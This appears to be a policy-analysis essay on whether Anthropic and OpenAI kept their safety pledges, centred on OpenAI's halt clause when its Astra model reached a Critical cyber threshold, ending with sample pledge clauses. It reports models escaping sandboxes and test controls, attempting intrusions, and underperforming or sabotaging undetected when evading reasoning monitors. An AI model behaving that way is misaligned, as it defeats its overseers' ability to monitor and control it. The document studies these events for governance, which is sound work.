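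Anthropic has a realistic chance of being excused only if foresight is one factor among several. A judge could then consider the policy's openness about revision, the real change in politics, and the possibility that a long pause would hand the lead to less careful companies. Against these, the judge would have to weigh people's reliance on the pledge and the benefit Anthropic gained from its apparent firmness. A reasonable judge might excuse the company from having to stop every foreign intelligence service if it published its evidence and accepted outside review. Excusing it from the duty to pause altogether would be much harder to justify, because pausing was the one part of the promise that Anthropic could always have kept on its own.

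## Case two: OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold

Anthropic rewrote its pledge before any model had met the condition for a pause, but OpenAI's halt clause was still in force in August 2026, when the company concluded that one of its models might have reached the Critical threshold. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its work on the model, confirmed that it had crossed the threshold, and released it. OpenAI presented its actions as following its framework and never asked to be excused from the clause.

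### What OpenAI promised in April 2025

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about and turn them into working attacks, called zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels", against many well-protected critical systems and with no person helping;
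- devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI warned that a model at the Critical threshold could lead to catastrophe if someone used it to hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. At this threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

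While OpenAI develops a Critical model, it must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, whether or not it plans to release the model. Section 4.4 of the framework requires additional safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the threshold.

OpenAI knew in 2025 that this part of the Preparedness Framework was unfinished. The appendix covers safeguards for the lower, High threshold, but OpenAI wrote the halt clause on the assumption that no standard yet existed for the Critical threshold. In section 4.4, OpenAI added that it had no Critical models and wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

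Section 4.3 contains an escape clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
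3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune noted that before the revision, OpenAI had said it would release no model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI adopted the looser terms well over a year before it had to apply them to Astra, so they were a valid amendment, even if one disagrees with them.

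OpenAI did not invoke the rival clause in its announcements about Astra. Because the clause set conditions for a competition exception, the company could hardly have used competition to justify abandoning its promise without meeting those conditions. The clause also probably could not have ended a halt, because it only lets OpenAI lower the level of its safeguards, and the halt lasts until OpenAI has decided what that level is.

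### From the first warning to the release

The main events took less than a month:

- **7 August 2026.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Other work on the model could continue.
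- **18 August.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so were many Astra workloads. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework.
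- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was Critical. During expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer underneath.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and published OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) with it.

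OpenAI reported that the response delayed its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns. But it did not stop altogether, as *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) pointed out.

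The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears, because it may have had little to do with the Critical threshold. OpenAI later explained that it had paused "certain" training, including some for Astra, to strengthen its training infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Astra had no part in that attack, although OpenAI announced the pause in the same post as the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's decision to stop insecure work on Astra from 7 August is better evidence, because it was based on the model's own test results.

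### When the duty fell due

Some critics thought OpenAI should already have halted in July. Nolan (2026) reported their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, two weeks before the Astra announcement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack met the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the model did not meet them, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

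Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. They might also require a demonstrated ability to exploit a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review.

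OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not rated the July models Critical. The critics could still rely on the other half of the definition, which does not mention severity, but they would have to show that Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and that the strategy was novel. The framework doesn't define either word precisely enough to settle this, so the July claim is plausible but unproven.

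The date for Astra is easier to establish. OpenAI could argue that the duty began only on 1 September, when it confirmed the result, and that everything it did in August was voluntary. The framework gives this some support, since it leaves the finding to a judgement based on all the evidence. But if the duty begins only at confirmation, a developer could avoid any halt by finishing its safeguards before its tests, and would have a reason to test slowly.

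OpenAI did not take that position at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The fairest date is therefore 7 August. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion, as Anthropic did when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

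However, "slow" is weaker than "halt". In its own announcement that day, OpenAI described its measures as steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". In the framework, OpenAI had told readers to expect no further development until it had specified a Critical standard.

### Specifying the safeguards and having them

Read literally, the halt clause would let OpenAI resume training once it had specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, even if it had built none of them. That would defeat the clause's apparent purpose, since safeguards cannot stop a cyberattack until they are built.

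The duty to have safeguards during development fills most of this gap. The best reading of the two commitments together is that OpenAI must stop until it knows which safeguards would be enough, and may then resume only with those safeguards working. The word "specified" makes sense on this reading, because nobody in 2025 could say what would make a Critical model safe to develop, and a halt would give the company time to find out.

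Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI ever produced a Critical standard. Its announcements between 7 August and 3 September contain no document with that name. The closest is a passage in the 1 September post on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI wrote there that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI did not specify how robust the prevention or how rapid the detection and containment had to be. It also published them four days after restarting the large run.

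The post of 18 August comes closer to a standard that someone could check. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company also designed its network controls so that no single security failure would let a model reach the internet. But these measures mainly concern training and testing, and barely address misuse by customers.

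OpenAI might reply that the clause does not require it to publish anything, and that it had a sufficient standard internally. That is possible. The company wrote in a post on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the previous weeks, but the post gives no completion date. If these requirements amounted to a complete Critical standard by 7 August, the clause may have required almost no halt. Otherwise, some training of Astra continued without the standard that was supposed to come first.

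Even a published standard might not have helped much if it resembled the one for High models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague", because safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be enough for a model of any capability. OpenAI used almost the same words in September 2026, when it said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". A reader cannot tell from this wording what additional safeguards a Critical model would need.

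The safeguards did improve. OpenAI tested whether people could trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran both models without their usual safeguards. Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did.

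These are good results, though the first still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. One of those safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had become less reliable. OpenAI reported in the safety overview that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

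Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model can undermine safeguards, its argument for those safeguards must still hold given that ability. OpenAI answered that it relies mainly on the model's good behaviour, treats monitoring as an additional layer, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That may be enough, but the framework gives no figure that an outsider could check it against, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

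### Whether this was performance

OpenAI partly kept its promise. It stopped the Astra work that it considered insecure and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, but it let other training of Astra continue. The halt clause has no exception for training that meets interim security controls.

A halt should arguably exempt evaluations, which help the company learn what the model can do, and research on safeguards, which may be the quickest way to end the halt. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved Astra workloads to the more secure systems, which suggests that it saw a difference between that work and other development. Ordinary training is harder to exempt, because developing a model normally means training it. Even a small training run under strict security is development, though it is safer than a large run without that security.

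For that part of the work, OpenAI needs to show that it had already specified a Critical standard. The burden of proof should be on the company, as it would be in California. If OpenAI can't show this, it breached the halt clause by any training of Astra it did after 7 August. Any breach was probably limited. OpenAI has a better case for the restart on 28 August, because it says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then.

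The release on 3 September falls under the separate duty to have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI said it had met this duty, and the published evidence does not prove otherwise. The framework permits a company to release a Critical model. Anyone who thinks no company should do so has a serious objection to the framework, but that objection does not show that OpenAI broke this part of its pledge.

OpenAI changed its practice while the old text stayed in force, so none of this was an amendment. OpenAI also did not claim to be released from its promise. A claim based on Astra's abilities would have failed, because those abilities triggered the promise to halt.

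OpenAI could have made a narrower request by asking an independent body to let it continue small training runs, under strict controls, while it finished writing the standard. It could have shown that it had made a real effort and spent considerable money, and the change would have affected only one part of the duty. That request might well have met the heavy burden that the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Rufo*. Instead, OpenAI decided for itself what the halt covered, so nobody outside the company had to agree.

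A regulator might not have been able to object either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws such as SB 53. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal ones. If that is the document the law requires OpenAI to follow, a promise to stop developing an unreleased model may fall outside it, just as Anthropic's policy may fall outside its legal framework.

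### Whether the models had outgrown the framework

OpenAI said on 18 August that the signs from its upcoming models called for "a broader approach" that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the company to mean that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Both The Next Web and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated from 2023.

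That makes the framework sound older than it was. OpenAI revised it substantially in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called it a "living document". When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A judge should therefore ask what the company foresaw as late as May 2026, ten weeks before it raised the alarm about Astra.

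The 2025 text covers most of what happened:

| Development in 2026 | What OpenAI had written in April 2025 | Did it foresee this? |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | It defined the threshold and promised to halt there | Yes |
| A Critical model is dangerous before release | It required safeguards during development | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's controls | It warned that models might bypass sandboxes and monitoring | Yes |
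| The framework needs revision | It expected to update the text before any model became Critical | Yes |
| A model below the Critical level needs close monitoring while it trains or takes tests | It tied most safeguards to release or large-scale internal use | Only in part |
| Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent more computing | It gave no estimate | Not the amount |

The largest gap concerns training and testing below the Critical level. OpenAI had required security controls for High models during development, but it had required safeguards against their misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use. In July it discovered that a model could do serious harm during a test. The Next Web reports that the new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

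OpenAI was therefore right that it needed a broader framework. From August it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests on models at least as capable as Sol, whether or not they were Critical. But a framework that requires too little for High models does not justify doing less for Critical ones, and OpenAI could have broadened the framework while halting work on Astra. Similarly, in the Danube case, the two states had to take new environmental knowledge into account in their project but could not use it to end the treaty.

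The cost of monitoring doesn't give OpenAI much reason to set aside its promise either. The halt clause does not depend on a budget, so it doesn't matter that the company had not predicted how much monitoring would cost. OpenAI had also written that stronger models would demand "a new level of planning and coordination across the company", which suggests it did not expect safety to be cheap.

The explanation is weakest on timing. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. On 1 September, the words "Preparedness Framework" in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Missing the update was probably not a breach in itself, because "we expect" is too tentative for a pledge under the International Law Commission's test of clear and specific terms. But the statement is good evidence that OpenAI knew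 what it still had to do, and it had almost sixteen months to do it.

The delay was also within the company's control. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. That happened too late to explain most of the delay, but it was a bad time to lose the team responsible for the framework.

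OpenAI continued to work on new rules after the release. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

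These later rules can bind OpenAI for future models, but they are not evidence that it had specified a Critical standard for Astra in August. When the company replaces the 2025 framework, readers should check whether the new version keeps a duty to stop. A safety case could be stricter than the old clause if someone independent can reject it. If OpenAI both writes and approves the case, it will have committed only to explaining why it is continuing, whereas the old clause committed it to halting.

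### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had argued over the wording of the same framework six months before the Astra announcement. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework requires against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The complaint relied on SB 53, which had taken effect in January. The statute deals with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026).

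OpenAI denied that the safeguards applied. According to Nolan, it argued that they are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

The disputed phrase comes from the framework's table of thresholds. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. In the safeguards column, it wrote that a High model needs protections against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy.

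OpenAI's reading makes some sense. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, so if the risk arises only when a model is autonomous, the safeguard may be required only then. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how harm could plausibly occur. The Midas Project faces a further difficulty. The entry concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers would not by itself prove a violation.

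But two other passages support the Midas Project. In the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that any model with High capabilities in a tracked area requires a report on misalignment safeguards. It did not say that the model must first demonstrate autonomy, although the heading "Potential response" suggests that the requirement is not firm. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomous ability as a claim OpenAI can make to show that misalignment is under control. On this reading, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to work independently for long, but it had to do so within the safeguards process rather than use the argument to skip it.

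The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the text, especially if one interprets unclear wording against the company that wrote it. But the case is not certain, and OpenAI benefits from the doubt as long as it decides what the framework means.

OpenAI did not provide the safeguards, but because the clause was ambiguous, it could say that it was not in breach. This put it in the same position as a promisor excused by changed circumstances, except that it did not have to identify any change, so nobody could ask whether it had foreseen one. It also did not have to show effort or good faith. An ambiguous clause can therefore be more useful to a developer than an escape clause, whose conditions the developer must prove it has met.

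The defence depended on a fact about one model that might soon not hold for newer ones. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnson said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could have removed the doubt soon after the complaint by stating in the framework whether the misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, but the April 2025 wording was still in force when it released Astra.

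## How to word a pledge that survives surprise

Several of the problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges arose because the drafters knew about a difficulty and left it unresolved. The six steps below deal with such difficulties in advance. Each has an invented sample clause, and together the clauses form one complete pledge about biological weapons. A developer that wants a longer model can start from the example frameworks mentioned in METR's *Published company policies*. METR calls these frameworks illustrative.

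The drafter first needs a duty for the six clauses to protect:

> *The duty.* If one of our models can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, we will not train, use or release it until an outside reviewer confirms that our filters block such help and that our security would stop organised criminals or any single employee from stealing the model. In the meantime, we may test the model and build these safeguards.

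The halt here lasts until the safeguards work, whereas OpenAI's lasts until the company has "specified" a standard. The duty also sets out which work may continue. It names the likely thieves because, as Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people at Anthropic disagreed about whether their ASL-3 security was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders.

The duty leaves the choice of security methods open. Karnofsky says the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected routine security as a result. The developer should also put the pledge in the document that SB 53 requires it to follow, because otherwise the state may be unable to enforce the pledge.

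### Step 1: list the foreseen events

The drafter can find most of these events in competitors' frameworks, published forecasts and the exceptions that staff proposed for earlier drafts. The people building the safeguards will also know what is most likely to delay that work.

A lawyer might object that listing an event gives up the chance to use it as an excuse, which is the candour problem again. But a list can also protect the promisor. The International Chamber of Commerce's model force majeure clause (ICC, 2020) lists events including war, embargoes, epidemics and strikes. Unless someone proves otherwise, the clause treats these events as unforeseeable and beyond the party's control. The party still has to prove that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the effects. An epidemic can therefore excuse a party that had epidemics in mind when it signed, because the contract provides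 for it. Naming an event hurts the promisor when the contract doesn't say what happens if the event occurs.

The list should also make clear how specifically to describe an event. Otherwise, a developer could admit that it foresaw competition but claim that it didn't expect so much of it, or so soon.

> *Clause 1.* We expect that any event listed in clause 2 may happen. An event still counts as expected if it comes earlier than we thought, is larger than we thought, or coincides with another listed event.

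### Step 2: say who bears each event

For each event, the drafter chooses one of three results: the developer bears the risk and the duty still applies, it changes the means but keeps the aim, or it is released from the duty.

*Clause 2.* These events affect our duty as follows:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A model reaches the threshold sooner than we expected | We bear this risk |
| The safeguards are late or cost more than we planned, even if a contractor is at fault | We bear this risk |
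| Governments do not regulate our competitors | We bear this risk |
| A competitor releases a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards | We adapt: we may use our model inside the company to build defences against theirs, after telling our staff, our board and the government that we are doing so and cannot show that our model is safe |
| A safeguard fails, or we find a better one | We adapt: we may replace it if the outside reviewer confirms that the new one protects the public at least as well |
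| A halt lasts two years | We adapt: the panel in clause 6 may approve different safeguards with the same aim |
| A law or court order that we did not seek forbids us to comply | We are free of the duty, as far and for as long as the order requires |

The row on contractors is stricter than the ICC's clause, which excuses a party for a contractor's failure if the contractor also meets the conditions for force majeure. The stricter rule seems right for a halt, because the safeguards are missing whoever is to blame. The two-year review deals with a halt that lasts far longer than anyone intended, which might have been a developer's best argument in an English court.

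### Wording the exception for competitors

The row on competitors is the hardest to write. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested one wording for a developer that believes its rivals' continued scaling poses an unacceptable risk. The developer may continue scaling in some scenarios if it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It must still work with governments on immediate limits on everyone, itself included. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the exception and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must also acknowledge that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe.

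That admission is the best part of METR's wording, because a company will not make it lightly. Karnofsky's short escape clause requires no admission. He would now tone down METR's language too, because he thinks a developer may spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. A developer in that position could not truthfully announce an immediate risk of catastrophe. The sample pledge therefore requires the developer to admit only that it cannot show its model to be safe.

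Anthropic took a different approach in an appendix to version 3.0 of its policy. It makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
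- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment gives competitors a modest reason to be careful, since their care obliges Anthropic to be careful too. But if three companies are close together and one of them is reckless, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The public probably needs protection most in that situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Because it has to delay only on clear or strong evidence, it can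 usually proceed when the evidence is missing.

A drafter can reverse this by keeping the duty in force unless the developer proves what its rivals have done, as OpenAI's rival clause does. The drafter could base the requirements for that proof on another part of Anthropic's version 3.0. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its own models add little to a high industry-wide risk, it must use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

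The exception would matter less if all developers had to stop at the same point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each shared threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

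Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they do, a developer cannot safely make its own halt depend on their proposal. It could also promise to adopt the shared threshold once one exists, if someone independent enforces that threshold and it is at least as strict as the developer's own.

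### Step 3: count an unclear test as a crossing

> *Clause 3.* We will treat a model as having reached the threshold unless our tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it has not. We will first make a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability. We may repeat the tests, but we will count every result and correct for the repetition. The duty applies until we finish testing.

METR (2024) proposed a similar rule in an example protocol for testing whether models can do harmful tasks on their own. The rule applies when a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the results) includes the threshold. The developer can then either run all the tasks again until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping when the result is favourable, or treat the model as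 above the threshold.

The correction matters because a model can pass by luck. Suppose a model exactly at the threshold has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a round of tests. If the developer ran ten separate rounds and reported only the best, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent. METR has found that results can vary widely between runs, even with identical instructions.

A half-hearted test can also make a developer confident in a false result. METR suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably get better performance from the model. If so, the developer put too little effort into the test, and the result understates the model's ability.

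Anthropic's long uncertainty about biological risk shows how hard this clause may be to follow. Karnofsky thinks a company that halts alone on such unclear evidence would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm, and he may well be right that its halt would not persuade other companies to stop. But Anthropic could treat an unclear result as if the threshold had been crossed without halting, because its safeguards were ready. The clause is hard to follow mainly for a developer that has not built such safeguards.

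### Step 4: halt by default if the safeguards are undefined

> *Clause 4.* A model is near the threshold if we cannot rule out that training with four times the effective computing power would take it across. Once a model is near, we will not start a larger training run until we have published the tests we will use and the standard our safeguards must meet.

Effective computing power reflects better algorithms as well as more or faster chips. METR gives a fourfold increase as an example of the next step a developer might want to take, and recommends adjusting test scores for what such a step could add. Under the clause, Anthropic would have had to define its ASL-4 safeguards, and OpenAI its Critical standard, before coming within one such step of needing them.

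A drafter needs a way to measure how close a model is to the threshold. METR's protocol does this for autonomous work by sorting tasks into levels. Tasks at each level take a person about four times as long as those at the level below. The protocol then converts a model's results into a length of time. If the threshold were eight hours, a safety margin of one level would begin at two hours. METR concedes that the time a task takes a person is not a very good measure of its difficulty for a model.

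OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". A developer can easily track perplexity during training, but it does not measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Later training may also make a model more useful to an attacker without improving its perplexity. Perplexity would work better as a signal to start the biology tests than as a substitute for them.

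A default can also depend on time alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its chief executive wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it ends on schedule even if the company has learned nothing, so a drafter should add it to the default halt rather than replace the halt with it.

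### Step 5: bar amendments near the trigger

> *Clause 5.* We may strengthen this pledge at any time. We may weaken it only by publishing the new text and our reasons 90 days before it takes effect. No such change applies to a model that was already near the threshold when we published the change, or to a later version of that model. We will not weaken a duty merely because we cannot meet it. These limits also apply to changes in our tests, definitions and interpretations.

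Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so readers may get no warning. The sentence about being unable to meet a duty adapts another part of version 3.0, where Anthropic says it will strive not to revise the goals in its safety roadmap "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". Anthropic calls those goals "not hard commitments", but the same principle would be more useful in a binding pledge.

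The clause covers tests because a developer can weaken a duty without changing its wording, by replacing a test that the model fails. METR warns that developers may face intense pressure to design new tests that produce the result they want. But it also expects early tests to be crude and thinks the right response to a worrying result will often be to pause and develop better ones. A drafter can address both concerns by letting the developer replace a test if an outside expert approves the new one before anyone runs it on the model.

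### What an exception should cost

The last step is to write a clause for events that nobody listed and decide how hard it should be to invoke. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that agrees to keep its trade barriers low knows that its industries may one day press for protection, but not when or how hard.

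In the model, two countries set trade barriers repeatedly. An escape clause lets a country under unusual pressure break its obligations for a time if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance, after which it goes back to cooperating. If the penalty is too light, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but a penalty that is too heavy may lead a country under severe pressure to abandon the agreement altogether. Countries accept the penalty voluntarily because they want the cooperation to continue, and the trade institution's main job is to verify that they have complied with it.

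An invented example shows how a price could work for a safety pledge. Suppose departing from the pledge would gain a developer 1, 5 or 20, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and harm other people by 8 in every case. The developer learns its gain before deciding, but outsiders cannot see it.

If departure is free, the developer always departs, because it always gains something. The average result for everyone together is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 − 8, which is −3.9. Under a rigid pledge it never departs, and the result is 0. If it may depart on condition that it pays 8 to the people it harms, it will depart only when it stands to gain 20, so the result is 0.1 × (20 − 8), or 1.2. The payment does not change the total, because other people receive what the developer pays.

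| Price of departing | When the developer departs | Result if the harm is 8 | Result if the harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | −3.9 | −95.9 |
| 3 | When it gains 5 or 20 | 0.3 | −36.5 |
| 8 | When it gains 20 | 1.2 | −8 |
| More than 20, or no exception | Never | 0 | 0 |

When the harm is 8, any price between 5 and 20 leads to the same decisions, so the drafter doesn't have to set it precisely. The exception does better than a rigid pledge because it lets the developer depart only when the gain exceeds the harm.

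If the harm is 100 and the price stays at 8, the developer still departs from the pledge when it can gain 20, and the result is −8, which is worse than under a rigid pledge. Raising the price to 100 would bring the result back to 0 because the developer would never pay it, but then the exception would achieve nothing.

The price could take several forms:

- *Money.* The developer could pay into a fund that prepares for epidemics. A fixed sum soon becomes trivial as models grow more valuable, so the payment should rise with what is at stake.
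- *Lost revenue.* A developer that gives up all income from the model during a departure has little commercial reason to depart. It might still do so to defend against an attack.
- *A public admission.* METR's wording charges this kind of price. It is easy to verify, but it could lose its sting if several companies made the same admission.
- *Delay.* Waiting is a real cost to a company in a race, but it may benefit nobody else. If the price of 8 in the example were pure waste, the result would fall from 1.2 to 0.4.

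The example only partly captures why irreversible harm favours rigid wording. No developer can pay more than it owns, so the most it could pay for a catastrophe may be far less than the harm. Money also cannot compensate people who have died. In the hat dispute, the United States could be told to restore its tariff concession once the emergency had passed, but nobody can recall a stolen model or an engineered virus. A developer that halts by mistake can restart later, although it may lose a great deal of money.

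A small error in the odds can also reverse the answer. Suppose the harm is usually 8, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it is 1,000. The average harm is then about 18, so a departure that gains 20 is barely worthwhile. If the true chance is one in fifty, the average harm is about 28 and the same departure is a mistake. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

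The best objection is that halting can also do harm, which the example sets at zero. Anthropic fears that if a careful company halts, careless ones could take the lead. When the harm is 100 and the gain is 20, departing from the pledge is better only if it would spare other people a loss of more than 80. That could happen, for instance, if the developer's model were the only defence against a rival's. A drafter should provide for such a case with a limited permission for defensive work, because general release would go much further than the objection requires.

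### Step 6: add a narrow clause for unlisted events

The ICC's model hardship clause is a good starting point. It requires a party to perform even if events have made this more onerous than the party could reasonably have anticipated. It makes an exception, and requires both parties to negotiate new terms, if the party proves that performance has become "excessively onerous" because of an event beyond its control, that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the event into account, and that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the event or its consequences.

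If the parties cannot agree, the ICC offers three options. Option A lets the disadvantaged party end the contract itself. Option B lets either party ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt or end the contract, while under option C the judge or arbitrator can only end it. Option A suits a safety pledge badly because there may be nobody with the right to claim that the termination was unlawful, as the other party to a contract can. Option B is better because an outsider can repair the part of the pledge that has failed and leave the rest in force.

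> *Clause 6.* We may ask an outside panel to change our duty if it becomes harmful to the people it protects because of an event that is not listed in clause 2, that we did not cause, and that no competent developer could reasonably have foreseen. We will propose a substitute protection, and publish our request and evidence at least 30 days before the panel decides. The panel may shorten this notice if lives are in immediate danger. The duty applies until the panel decides. The panel may allow only the smallest change that solves the problem, for up to 120 days at a time. It may never allow us to release the model without the safeguards. For every dollar we spend on work that the panel allows, we will pay a dollar into an independent fund for defence against epidemics. No other unlisted event releases us from this pledge.

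The clause differs from the ICC's in its test for excusing a party. A contract can reasonably excuse a party that faces ruinous costs, but a halt clause is supposed to be costly to the developer. The test in the sample clause is therefore whether keeping the duty has become harmful to the public. For example, the halt might prevent anyone from using the model to help treat a wholly unexpected disease. The substitute protection might then be to run the model on isolated computers, with two people from outside the company approving each use.

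The 120-day limit comes from the ICC's force majeure clause, which lets either party end the contract after that time. The pledge instead requires the developer to justify the exception again after 120 days. The ICC clause also requires the party invoking it to give notice without delay, limit the effects of the event, and resume performance when the obstacle has gone. A longer pledge could include all three requirements.

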